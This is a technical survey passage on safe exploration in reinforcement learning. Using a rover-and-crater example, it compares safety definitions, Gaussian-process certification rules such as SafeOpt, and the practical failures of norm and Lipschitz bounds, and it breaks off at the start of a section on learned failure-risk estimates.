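# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Predicting Risk and Guaranteeing Stability or a Way Back

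## What safe exploration requires, and which guarantee to choose

Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning concerned with agents whose mistakes do real damage while they are still learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. A bad trial in a simulator wastes only computing time, but one on a robot or a vehicle can break something, occasionally for good. Researchers have tried to predict which actions are dangerous before the agent takes them, and to confine the agent to states from which it will settle back to a known state, or at least can return to one.

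"Safe" refers to several different properties in this work, and a method that guarantees one may allow behavior that violates another. A designer therefore has to choose the property before choosing the method.

### A rover and a crater

Suppose a rover has landed on a plateau with a crater at its edge. Like the Mars Science Laboratory, the rover that *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) took as its model, it stays upright on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping. The crater wall slopes at 20 degrees, so the rover can drive down it without tipping over but can never drive back up.

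The *state* $s$ is whatever matters about the present situation, which in this example is the square of ground under the rover. An *action* $a$ is a move to a neighbouring square, or waiting. The *transition* rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state. A move nearly always succeeds on firm ground, but the rover may slide on sand. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores each step. The rover earns 1 point for every step of surveying on the plateau, 5 points for the drive down the crater wall, where there is fresh rock to photograph, and nothing once it is on the crater floor. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rover's rule for choosing an action in each state. The states, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

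Most learning algorithms estimate a value function, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, surveying the plateau forever is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, while descending from the rim is worth 5. A rover that knew both numbers would stay on the plateau. But it has to estimate them from experience, and it can get direct experience of the descent only by descending.

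### Why trial and error fails here

Exploration algorithms with efficiency proofs steer the agent towards whatever it has tried least. The well-known R-MAX algorithm adds a bonus equal to the largest reward in the environment to every transition the agent does not yet know well. The rover would therefore rate the unvisited crater as the best place on the map and drive into it.

The proofs survive because they assume that this cannot matter. They take the environment to be *ergodic*, which Moldovan and Abbeel define as every state being reachable from every other by some policy:

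$$\forall s,s'\;\;\exists \pi:\;\;\Pr\big[\text{the agent eventually reaches } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\big]=1$$

In such a world, an agent can recover from every mistake. They complain that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although a crashed helicopter cannot take off again.

The bounds on *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, depend on this assumption. Auer and colleagues showed that regret after $T$ steps is at most roughly $D\,S\sqrt{AT}$, a result that *REGAL* (2012) restates. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$, the diameter, is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. The travel time from the crater floor to the plateau is infinite, so $D$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret.

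*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) lifted part of the restriction. Its algorithm copes with states that the agent can never reach, such as brick patterns in the game Breakout that no sequence of play produces. Older optimistic algorithms keep trying to reach these states and keep losing reward at a steady rate. The analysis still assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out craters that the agent could enter but not leave.

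*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what can happen when the assumption is dropped altogether. It considers agents guaranteed to become optimal eventually in any computable environment. If the true environment offers no way of earning near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every conceivable event either happens to such an agent or becomes permanently impossible for it to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if it tried. This happens because an agent that can rule nothing out has to keep testing everything. The optimality criterion does not measure the damage, since it compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position. A rover on the crater floor counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

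This report uses "ergodic" in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, but the word has stricter and quite different senses elsewhere. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a textbook definition under which an MDP is ergodic only if every fixed deterministic policy leads into a single recurrent set of states. The paper focuses mainly on a third sense, in which one agent's average reward over a long time equals the average over many agents at one moment.

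### Four requirements, and how the rover separates them

The simplest requirement is a threshold that holds in every visited state. Let $z(s)$ be a measurable safety feature; for the rover, take the degrees of tilt it has in hand before tipping over, which is 45 minus the slope. The requirement is

$$z(s_t)\ge h \quad\text{for every step } t.$$

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) starts from this condition. With the threshold at $h=5$, the crater wall passes with 25 degrees to spare. The crater floor is flat and scores 45, the best on the map. A rover that always obeys the threshold can therefore still get stuck there permanently.

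An expected cost budget is looser. The designer attaches a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ to undesirable steps and limits the average total over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP. Because the limit applies to an average, it permits disasters up to a fixed rate. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a direct route through a crowd, worth about 89 points a trip on average, or a detour worth 80. On each direct trip, there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. If destruction counts as 1 toward the limit and the limit is 0.01 per trip, the direct route is allowed. The robot has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred such trips. Over its whole life it earns 8,910 points on average, which a robot taking the detour passes on its 112th trip.

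A cost budget can also limit the probability of harm. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. If the expected cost is at most $\delta$, so is that probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a proof along these lines, which is exact without discounting, and stresses that the converse does not hold. For example, suppose the crater floor is unsafe and a rover has a 1% chance of sliding in halfway through a 100-step run and staying there for the remaining 50 steps. The expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, but the probability of entering an unsafe state is 0.01. A budget of 0.01 would therefore forbid this policy, even though it satisfies a probability limit of 0.01.

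Stability comes from control theory and belongs to a policy and a target state together. Write the motion under the policy as $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t))$ and put the target at the origin. A region of attraction $\mathcal{R}$ is a set such that

$$x_0\in\mathcal{R}\;\Rightarrow\; x_t\in\mathcal{R}\ \text{for all } t>0\quad\text{and}\quad \lim_{t\to\infty}x_t=0.$$

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) treats leaving the region of attraction as the failure to avoid. Whether this keeps the rover out of the crater depends on the target. If the policy is "drive to base", the crater floor lies outside the region, so a stability guarantee excludes it. But if the target is the lowest point of the crater and the policy is "roll downhill", the whole bowl is a region of attraction and the rover is stable at the bottom.

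Returnability asks whether a way back exists. Turchetta and colleagues build it up one step at a time. Let $S$ be the states that pass the threshold, $\bar S$ the states the agent must be able to get back to, and $f(s,a)$ the state that action $a$ leads to. The states with a safe return in one step are

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar S)=\bar S\,\cup\,\{s\in S\mid \exists a:\ f(s,a)\in\bar S\}.$$

Repeatedly substituting the result for $\bar S$ adds the states that need two steps, then three, until the set stops growing. The crater floor never enters the set because no move from the floor ends on the plateau. Their agent may visit only states that pass the threshold, are reachable from the current safe set, and are returnable. Moldovan and Abbeel instead define return by its probability. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) uses a learned estimate of whether a reset policy will succeed,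 without a theorem to support it.

Stability and returnability are easy to confuse. Stability means that the system will return home if the current policy keeps running. Returnability means only that some policy would bring the agent home if someone switched to it. A rover that circles the plateau forever is always returnable, but it isn't stable because it never settles anywhere. The table shows three behaviours. Each step on ground that fails the threshold adds one unit of cost, and the budget is 2.

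| What the rover does | Threshold in every state | Cost budget of 2 | Settles at base | Can return through safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into the crater and parks | Met | Met (cost 0) | No | No |
| Circles the plateau without end | Met | Met (cost 0) | No | Yes |
| Drives home by its only route, across one over-steep square | Broken | Met (cost 1) | Yes | No |

When transitions are random, labeling states as safe or unsafe is not enough, and the guarantee has to apply to the policy. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same state and action, and differ only in how often they take the risk.

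### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

Each requirement can apply to only the final policy or to every policy the agent runs during training. For a cost budget $d$, the weaker version requires $J_c(\pi^*)\le d$ for the final policy $\pi^*$, while the stronger version requires $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ in every episode $n$.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tabulated the guarantees of several dozen algorithms. Among those that learn by interaction under a cost budget, including the widely used constrained policy optimization, only one had a guarantee that covered training. Such guarantees were common among algorithms with a limit at every step. Two more recent papers, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and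 colleagues, 2026), prove that their methods stay within a budget during training, under stated assumptions.

Even in the stronger version, the budget resets with each episode. If a crash counts as 1 toward the budget and $d=0.01$, a thousand episodes that each stay within budget may contain ten crashes on average.

### Free resets and single runs

The standard set-up, which divides training into many short attempts called episodes, also assumes that something returns the agent to the start after each one. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, model this as an intervention that occurs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. An intervention returns the agent to one of the usual starting states; otherwise the environment's own transition rule determines the next state. Typical benchmarks reset the agent every 100 to 1,000 steps, which on a robot means every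 few seconds or minutes. Sharma, Xu and colleagues consider it reasonable to arrange an intervention every few hours or days, which corresponds to 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

In this model, if the chance $\epsilon$ of a reset at each step is above zero, the rover gets out of the crater after $1/\epsilon$ steps on average, so the crater only delays it. This delay doesn't matter in a simulator. In a laboratory, somebody has to walk over and lift the robot out. This is called a hard reset, and Eysenbach and colleagues observe that data collection stops entirely while the robot waits for it. On Mars $\epsilon$ is zero, so the whole run is one episode with no resets.

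How one evaluates the agent also matters. Sharma and colleagues distinguish *deployment* evaluation, which tests the trained policy from a fresh start, from *continuing* evaluation, which adds up the reward over the agent's whole lifetime. A deployment score may not reflect damage done during training.

### What the designers must supply

No algorithm can guarantee safety in an environment it knows nothing about. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent faces two untried actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Whatever probability the algorithm gives each action, it picks the wrong one at least half the time in at least one of the two possible environments. If there are ten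 untried actions and only one is safe, the worst-case failure rate is at least nine in ten. More data does not help, because the agent can only learn where an action leads by taking the irreversible step. A rover can avoid the problem by staying parked, but only because its designers already know that parking is safe.

Resets alone do not remove the difficulty. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, consider an agent that knows only that some policy avoids all resets from its first state. Any learning algorithm takes some action there with constant probability. If that action leads to a failure, and the reset then puts the agent in a state where every action fails, the number of resets grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They avoid this by assuming that every episode starts in a state from which a reset-free policy exists,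 and prove that the number of resets then grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. A hundred times as many episodes lead to about ten times as many resets, so failures become rare but remain possible.

What designers supply in practice comes in several forms, often combined:

- A safe seed, meaning states or a policy that they know to be safe at the outset. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without one. Their seed must also be connected, so that the agent can travel between any two of its states without leaving it; one square on which the rover can wait is enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues need an initial policy that stabilises the system in some small region around the target.
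- A limit on how fast things change. If the safety feature has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $z(s')\ge z(s)-L\,d(s,s')$, where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states. Suppose the slope at the rim is 10 degrees, which leaves 35 in hand, and slopes change by at most 2 degrees per metre. With $h=5$ the rover can certify everything within 15 metres before going there. (Real measurements are noisy, so algorithms use the lower end of a confidence bound.) At a cliff edge no finite $L$ exists and the inference collapses.
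- A simulator, or a physical model, with a known limit on its error. Vignola and colleagues require such a limit and also at least one policy that stays within budget, with some margin, in every environment the limit allows.
- Offline data, recorded earlier by people or by another controller. Training on recordings alone involves no contact with the real system and so carries no risk, as Wachi and colleagues point out, though the resulting policy still has to meet the real system eventually.
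- A backup policy that takes over when the exploring policy is about to leave the safe set. Wendl and colleagues obtain theirs from offline data or a simulator.

Each of these requirements is an assumption in a theorem. If the designers assume that the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre and it actually changes by 6, the proof is still valid, but its guarantee no longer applies and the rover may tip over. Knowing that one requirement is met also doesn't show that another is. The Lipschitz limit on slope doesn't establish that the rover can get back, so Turchetta and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

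A human mentor can stand in for prior knowledge. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states and reuses the answers in similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both go to zero, even when errors can be irreversible and the agent is never reset. Convergence can be very slow. The bound on regret, the total shortfall, grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, where $n$ is the dimension of the state space. For $n=10$, leaving constants aside, the bound on the average shortfall falls by only about half after a million steps.

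### Matching the requirement to the system

A threshold suits harm that is immediate and shows up in one measurable quantity, such as tipping over or an overdose, where even one breach is too many. Wachi and colleagues name medical treatment and planetary exploration as the usual applications. They also describe a threshold that varies with time, as a speed limit does along a road.

Cost budgets suit harm that accumulates in small amounts, such as wear on a gearbox or energy drawn from a battery. More algorithms exist for them than for any other guarantee, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same methods handle both. This convenience does not justify using a cost budget where a single event ends the run.

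A stability guarantee suits systems that must stay near an operating point, such as an inverted pendulum, a hovering quadrotor, or the water level in a tank. It doesn't suit a robot that has to cover as much ground as possible, because that task requires it to keep moving.

Returnability is for tasks in which the agent leaves home, may make moves it can't undo, and has nobody nearby to help. Mapping is the obvious example, but manipulation is another, since a robot arm can push an object out of reach and then have nothing left to practise on.

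Requirements can be combined, as Turchetta and colleagues combine threshold and return, but each added requirement reduces where the agent can go. Suppose a 6-degree slope runs down from one side of the plateau, and the rover cannot climb it. Under returnability, the rover will never go down unless it knows another way back, however good the rock below is. If the mission must reach that rock, its designers have to accept a one-way trip and require only the threshold.

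## Predicting danger from a model with error bounds

Given a limit on how fast slopes change, the rover at the crater's rim could certify the 15 metres around it from a single reading. That calculation assumes the reading is exact and leaves out the rover's other measurements. Real sensors are noisy, and after a day's driving the rover may have hundreds of readings that are relevant to the next square. To judge a square it has never visited, the rover needs a prediction based on all of them, with a margin of error wide enough to include the true slope.

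### Prediction and uncertainty

A Gaussian process supplies both. It treats the values of the safety feature $z$ at different states as jointly normal random variables, and a function called the kernel, $k(s,s')$, gives the covariance between the values at any two states. Covariance is usually high between neighbours and fades with distance, at a rate the designer sets through a length scale. Suppose the agent has readings $\mathbf{y}_t=(y_1,\dots,y_t)$ from $t$ states, each with noise of variance $\eta^2$. Let $\mathbf{k}_t(s)$ list the covariances between $s$ and the measured states, and let the matrix $K_t$ hold the covariances among the measured states themselves. If the designer's prior guess is zero everywhere, the prediction at $s$ and its variance are

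$$\mu_t(s)=\mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(K_t+\eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t$$

$$\sigma_t^2(s)=k(s,s)-\mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(K_t+\eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(s)$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at its prior value $k(s,s)$ and drops as readings accumulate nearby.

Turchetta and colleagues modelled the height of Martian ground in this way, with a length scale of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and sensor noise of 0.075 metres. With these settings, a single reading leaves a standard deviation of 0.075 metres at the spot measured and 0.9 metres one metre away. At 14.5 metres away, the standard deviation is still 8.5 metres, so the reading reduces the uncertainty there only slightly.

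The formula for the variance does not include the readings $\mathbf{y}_t$, so a surprising reading moves the prediction but does not widen the margin. If the kernel describes ground that is smoother than the real terrain, the margins stay too narrow however far the readings fall from the predictions. Designers often refit the kernel as data come in, but the standard safety proofs assume it stays fixed.

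### The certification rule

The agent turns the prediction into an interval by choosing a multiplier $\beta$:

$$l_t(s)=\mu_t(s)-\beta\,\sigma_t(s),\qquad u_t(s)=\mu_t(s)+\beta\,\sigma_t(s)$$

It then certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ already in the safe set satisfies

$$l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, $d$ the distance and $h$ the safety threshold. Take $l(s')=5$, $L=2$ and $h=1$. At distance $d$ the feature can be no lower than $5-2d$, which stays at or above 1 as long as $d\le 2$, so the rule certifies everything within distance 2. The agent can then go to the edge of that disc and measure. If the lower bound there comes out at 4, the rule certifies another 1.5 units beyond it, but if it comes out at 1 the safe set stops growing in that direction.

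*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this rule in an algorithm called SafeOpt. The agent tries one setting at a time from a finite list, such as electrode configurations for stimulating an injured spinal cord, rather than moving through an environment. Every setting it tries must score above the threshold. Within the safe set, SafeOpt marks the settings that could still turn out to be the best and those that would enlarge the set if their true value were as high as the upper bound. It then tries the marked setting with the widest interval. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so a setting certified as safe stays certified.

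Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually comes within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best setting it can safely reach. It cannot reach a better setting if unsafe ones lie in between, and no algorithm relying on the same information could do better. In tests on film ratings, an algorithm without the safety rule soon recommended films below the threshold, while SafeOpt very rarely did. Turchetta and colleagues extended the rule to agents that have to travel between states.

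Sui and colleagues also described a variant without a Lipschitz constant, which certifies a state as safe when that state's own lower bound is at least $h$. Turchetta and colleagues used this variant in their experiments. Its safety depends entirely on whether $\beta$ is large enough.

### What sets β in theory

The Gaussian process treats the safety feature as a random draw, but there is only one crater, and its slopes are fixed. The safety theorems therefore treat $z$ as a fixed unknown function, with chance entering only through the noise. They need some limit on how awkward the function can be, and they get it from the kernel. Adding up copies of the kernel centred at different states, $z(\cdot)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(s_i,\cdot)$, produces a family of functions known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and each has a norm:

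$$\|z\|_k^2=\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(s_i,s_j)$$

The norm is large for functions with big swings over distances that are short compared with the length scale.

SafeOpt's theorem uses the interval $\mu\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma$ with

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on the squared norm, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure the designer will accept over the whole run. The information gain $\gamma_t$ is the most information that any $t$ readings could give about the function. It grows slowly for a smooth kernel, because each reading also gives a lot of information about the function's values at nearby points.

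These constants make the interval enormous. With $B=1$, $\gamma_t=1$, $t=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, it extends 363 standard deviations either side of the prediction, and an agent using it would certify almost nothing. Later proofs did much better. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a version that the agent can compute from its own data. If the noise level in the model is correct and no greater than 1, and $B$ now limits the norm itself, it is

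$$\beta_t=B+\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\eta^2\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

and here $\beta_t$ multiplies $\sigma$ directly. The determinant measures the information in the readings actually taken, and its logarithm is at most $2\gamma_t$. The same inputs now give at most 3.8 standard deviations instead of 363. But if the norm is 10 instead of 1, the multiplier rises to 12.8, and more data cannot reduce it.

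### Two standard deviations in practice

In experiments from 2016 and 2017, Turchetta and colleagues and Berkenkamp and colleagues both fixed $\beta$ at 2 instead of using the theoretical values, because the proved intervals were too wide for efficient learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues multiply $\sigma$ by $\beta$, which gives two standard deviations, but Turchetta and colleagues define the interval with $\sqrt{\beta}$, so a literal reading gives only 1.41.

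Both teams acknowledge that the choice weakens the guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues describe it as aiming for safety at each iteration separately, and Berkenkamp and colleagues describe it as a condition that holds with high probability for each state, so neither guarantee covers the whole run at once.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of many steps fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. A risk of 0.005% per step therefore keeps the joint risk over 1,000 steps to at most 5%. For a normal distribution, this means setting the lower bound about 3.9 standard deviations below the mean. At two standard deviations, the one-sided risk is 2.3% per step, so on average about 23 of the 1,000 lower bounds would lie above the true value.

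Most of those 23 would do no harm, since an accident also requires the true value to be below the threshold, and many states are well above it. Errors at neighbouring states tend to occur together, which makes the union bound pessimistic. The multiplier also grows slowly with the number of judgments. An agent that judges all 2,500 squares of a 50-by-50 grid at each of 1,000 steps makes 2.5 million judgments, yet the multiplier for a joint risk of 5% is only about 5.5.

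If the normal model is right, joint safety requires an interval two or three times as wide. But the figures of 3.9 and 5.5 depend on the real function looking like a typical draw from the Gaussian process. If it does not, the theorem requires the norm bound $B$.

### The missing norm bound

SafeOpt is a Bayesian optimization method, meaning it uses a statistical model to search for the best setting of a system. Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when $\beta$ or $B$ is too small. Every SafeOpt-type implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretical $\beta$ with a rule-of-thumb value, typically 2, 3 or 4.

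One experiment generated 100 functions with norm 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. The function left that range at some point in an average of 27% of cases, with a spread of 39 percentage points, so the intervals failed far more often on some functions than on others.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The table gives their results, with $\delta=0.01$ wherever the theoretical formula applies. The last column is the final setting's margin over the safety threshold, as a share of the best possible margin.

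| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Margin achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

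With the norm bound set at a quarter of the true norm, the failure rate averaged 0.859% across functions but exceeded 13% on the worst one. The theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, so a designer who checked only the average might wrongly conclude that the method was working. A larger bound is safer but restricts exploration. At twice the true norm, more than two thirds of the runs never left the starting set.

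A correct norm bound is not enough if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe. (They also report a rate of 12.57% over all runs, which cannot be right if 9.43% is the worst case.)

In practice, engineers have no way of knowing $B$. There are many formulas for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) draws the same conclusion for control engineers. A geologist can say that slopes in a region rarely change by more than 2 degrees per metre, but nobody has comparable intuitions about a norm that depends on the kernel as well as the ground. Engineers cannot safely find $B$ by trial and error either, because a badly chosen value can cause an accident.

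### Proposed repairs

Fiedler and colleagues' own repair takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their Lipschitz-only method certifies $s$ from a single earlier reading $y$ at $s'$:

$$y-E-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$$

where $E$ is an upper limit on the size of the noise. A reading of 5.5 with $E=0.5$ gives the same lower bound of 5 as before, and so the same safe distance of 2. The Gaussian process only suggests which certified setting to try next, so a poor model wastes trials but cannot make one unsafe. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, safety is certain and not just probable. In return, the method loses SafeOpt's proof that it will eventually find the best reachable setting. It also can't narrow its margin by averaging repeated readings.

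The results in the table are somewhat better than this method would achieve on a real system. For each test function, the experimenters computed the Lipschitz constant from the function itself and added 10%, which nobody can do on a real system. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm, and that the noise limit is also unknown.

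They estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, computes each one's norm, discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as $B$. As readings accumulate, the random functions resemble the real one more closely and the estimate tightens. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for only two. They also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, all safe.

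At the paper's settings, the guaranteed probability is only $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89%. The first factor is the probability that the norm estimate is high enough, and the second is the probability that the intervals then hold. The 89% figure itself holds only with 99% confidence. The proof also assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a prior belief about the function, but argue that fixing a norm bound in advance does too.

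Fiedler and colleagues point out a circularity in estimating Lipschitz constants that applies equally to norms. The agent needs readings to make the estimate, and it must collect them safely before it has one. The readings also come from the safe region, and the function may behave quite differently outside it. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by $a$ at every step. It settles down with $a=0.9999$ and diverges with $a=1.0001$, so a tiny change in $a$ causes an enormous change in performance. They respond by estimating separate norms for small regions around the readings. This lets the agent ignore rough behaviour far away, but the estimate still matters most at the edge of the safe set.

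Newer work has not settled the matter. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles more kinds of noise but still assumes the norm is known. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives its error bounds from randomly sampled functions and uses the lower bounds to certify settings. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) says the usual confidence bounds are often conservative and depend on a norm bound and the right kernel, and that finding a valid Lipschitz bound is not trivial either.

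### Substitutes for Gaussian process intervals

Gaussian processes are also slow. The computation needed to update one grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as much. Several substitutes need less computation or handle complicated systems better.

A neural-network ensemble is a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The agent uses their disagreement as the margin of error. Ensembles can handle systems with dozens of measured quantities. Berkenkamp and colleagues' safety theorem applies to any model, including an ensemble, whose intervals contain the true dynamics everywhere with probability $1-\delta$, but no theorem shows that an ensemble has this property. The networks share their data and usually their design, so they can all make the same error, and the estimated uncertainty is then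 small where the error is large.

Vignola and colleagues work with sampled dynamics. Their algorithm draws $M$ complete models of how the system might behave from a Gaussian process, trims each one to fit the confidence intervals, and accepts a policy only if it stays within the cost budget, with some margin, under every model. The guarantee requires at least one sample to lie within a small distance $\zeta$ of the truth. For a system with $n$ state variables, enough samples for this are

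$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

where $\phi(\zeta)$ is a positive number that grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. Even if $\phi$ were zero, a norm bound of $B=3$ and $\delta=0.05$ would call for about 270 samples with one state variable and nearly 200 million with four. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover runs with fewer. The approach still has a measurable benefit. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent exceeded its budget when the designers applied the limit only to the average model, and stayed within it when they applied the limit to every sample.

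Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a much older method, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. It predicts the value at a state by a weighted average of the readings within a fixed distance $\lambda$, called the bandwidth. On a finite map the agent can keep running totals for each square and update only the squares near a new reading, so each update takes the same time however long the run has been. In the simplest version all readings within the bandwidth count equally, and with $N$ of them the error is at most

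$$L\lambda+\frac{\eta\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Big)}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\eta$ now limits how widely the noise spreads. The term $L\lambda$ allows for the difference between a state and its neighbours, and the rest allows for noise. A union bound over the states is already built in, so the guarantee covers every state and every step jointly.

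Murali and colleagues used $L=0.08$, $\lambda=1$, $\eta=0.04$ and $\delta=0.05$ in their experiments on a 400-square grid, which gives a margin of 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. The margin never falls below $L\lambda=0.08$. A smaller bandwidth $\lambda$ would lower that limit but leave fewer readings to average. The estimator therefore needs more readings than a Gaussian process, although in their tests it certified a larger area in less computing time. It needs no norm bound but does need a correct Lipschitz constant. If $L$ is too small, both the margin and the certification rule are wrong.

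| Estimator | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Sign that an assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, theoretical $\beta$ | Right kernel, valid norm bound, known noise level | Joint, over all states and steps | Readings outside the intervals; a safe set that never grows if the bound is far too high |
| Gaussian process, $\beta=2$ | The function is typical of the model | At most per state or per step | Readings outside the intervals more often than expected |
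| Sampled dynamics | As for the theoretical $\beta$, plus enough samples | Joint over episodes, for expected cost | Real transitions far from every sample |
| Neural-network ensemble | The networks disagree wherever they are wrong | None | Large errors where the networks agree |
| Nadaraya-Watson | Valid Lipschitz constant, known noise level | Joint, over all states and steps | Nearby readings that differ by more than $L$ allows |

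### Catching a bad model before an accident

An agent can check some of these signs as it explores. Suppose $L=2$ and the noise never exceeds 0.5. Two readings one metre apart can then differ by at most 3, with 2 coming from the ground and 0.5 from the noise in each reading. If they differ by 4, either the Lipschitz constant or the noise limit is wrong. SafeOpt intersects its intervals, which gives another test. If every interval contains the true value, so does their intersection, so an empty intersection proves that at least one interval was wrong.

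Noise can also cause false alarms. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a safe state just above the threshold may give a reading below it, and an operator might then stop the machine unnecessarily. In their experiments they set $E$ to twice the true noise limit to prevent this, but this made exploration slower.

Passing such tests does not show that the model is right, because all the readings come from states the agent has already certified as safe, where it has the most data and the errors are smallest. The agent next has to certify states just outside that region. If the model is overconfident there, the agent may get no sign of the error until it is tipping over. In their Mars experiments, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. They could do this because they had a map of the terrain, which a rover exploring unknown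 ground would not have.

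## Predicting danger with a learned estimate of failure

A Gaussian process needs a safety feature, such as slope, that the agent can measure before anything goes wrong. Many dangers have no such feature. A walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, but no single reading measures how close it is to falling, and the only clear signal is the fall itself. For systems like this, the agent can learn the probability of failure directly from experience, with the same methods it uses to predict reward.

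### Risk as a value function

Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), mark certain states as failure states, which end the run. The risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability of ever reaching the set $F$ of failure states:

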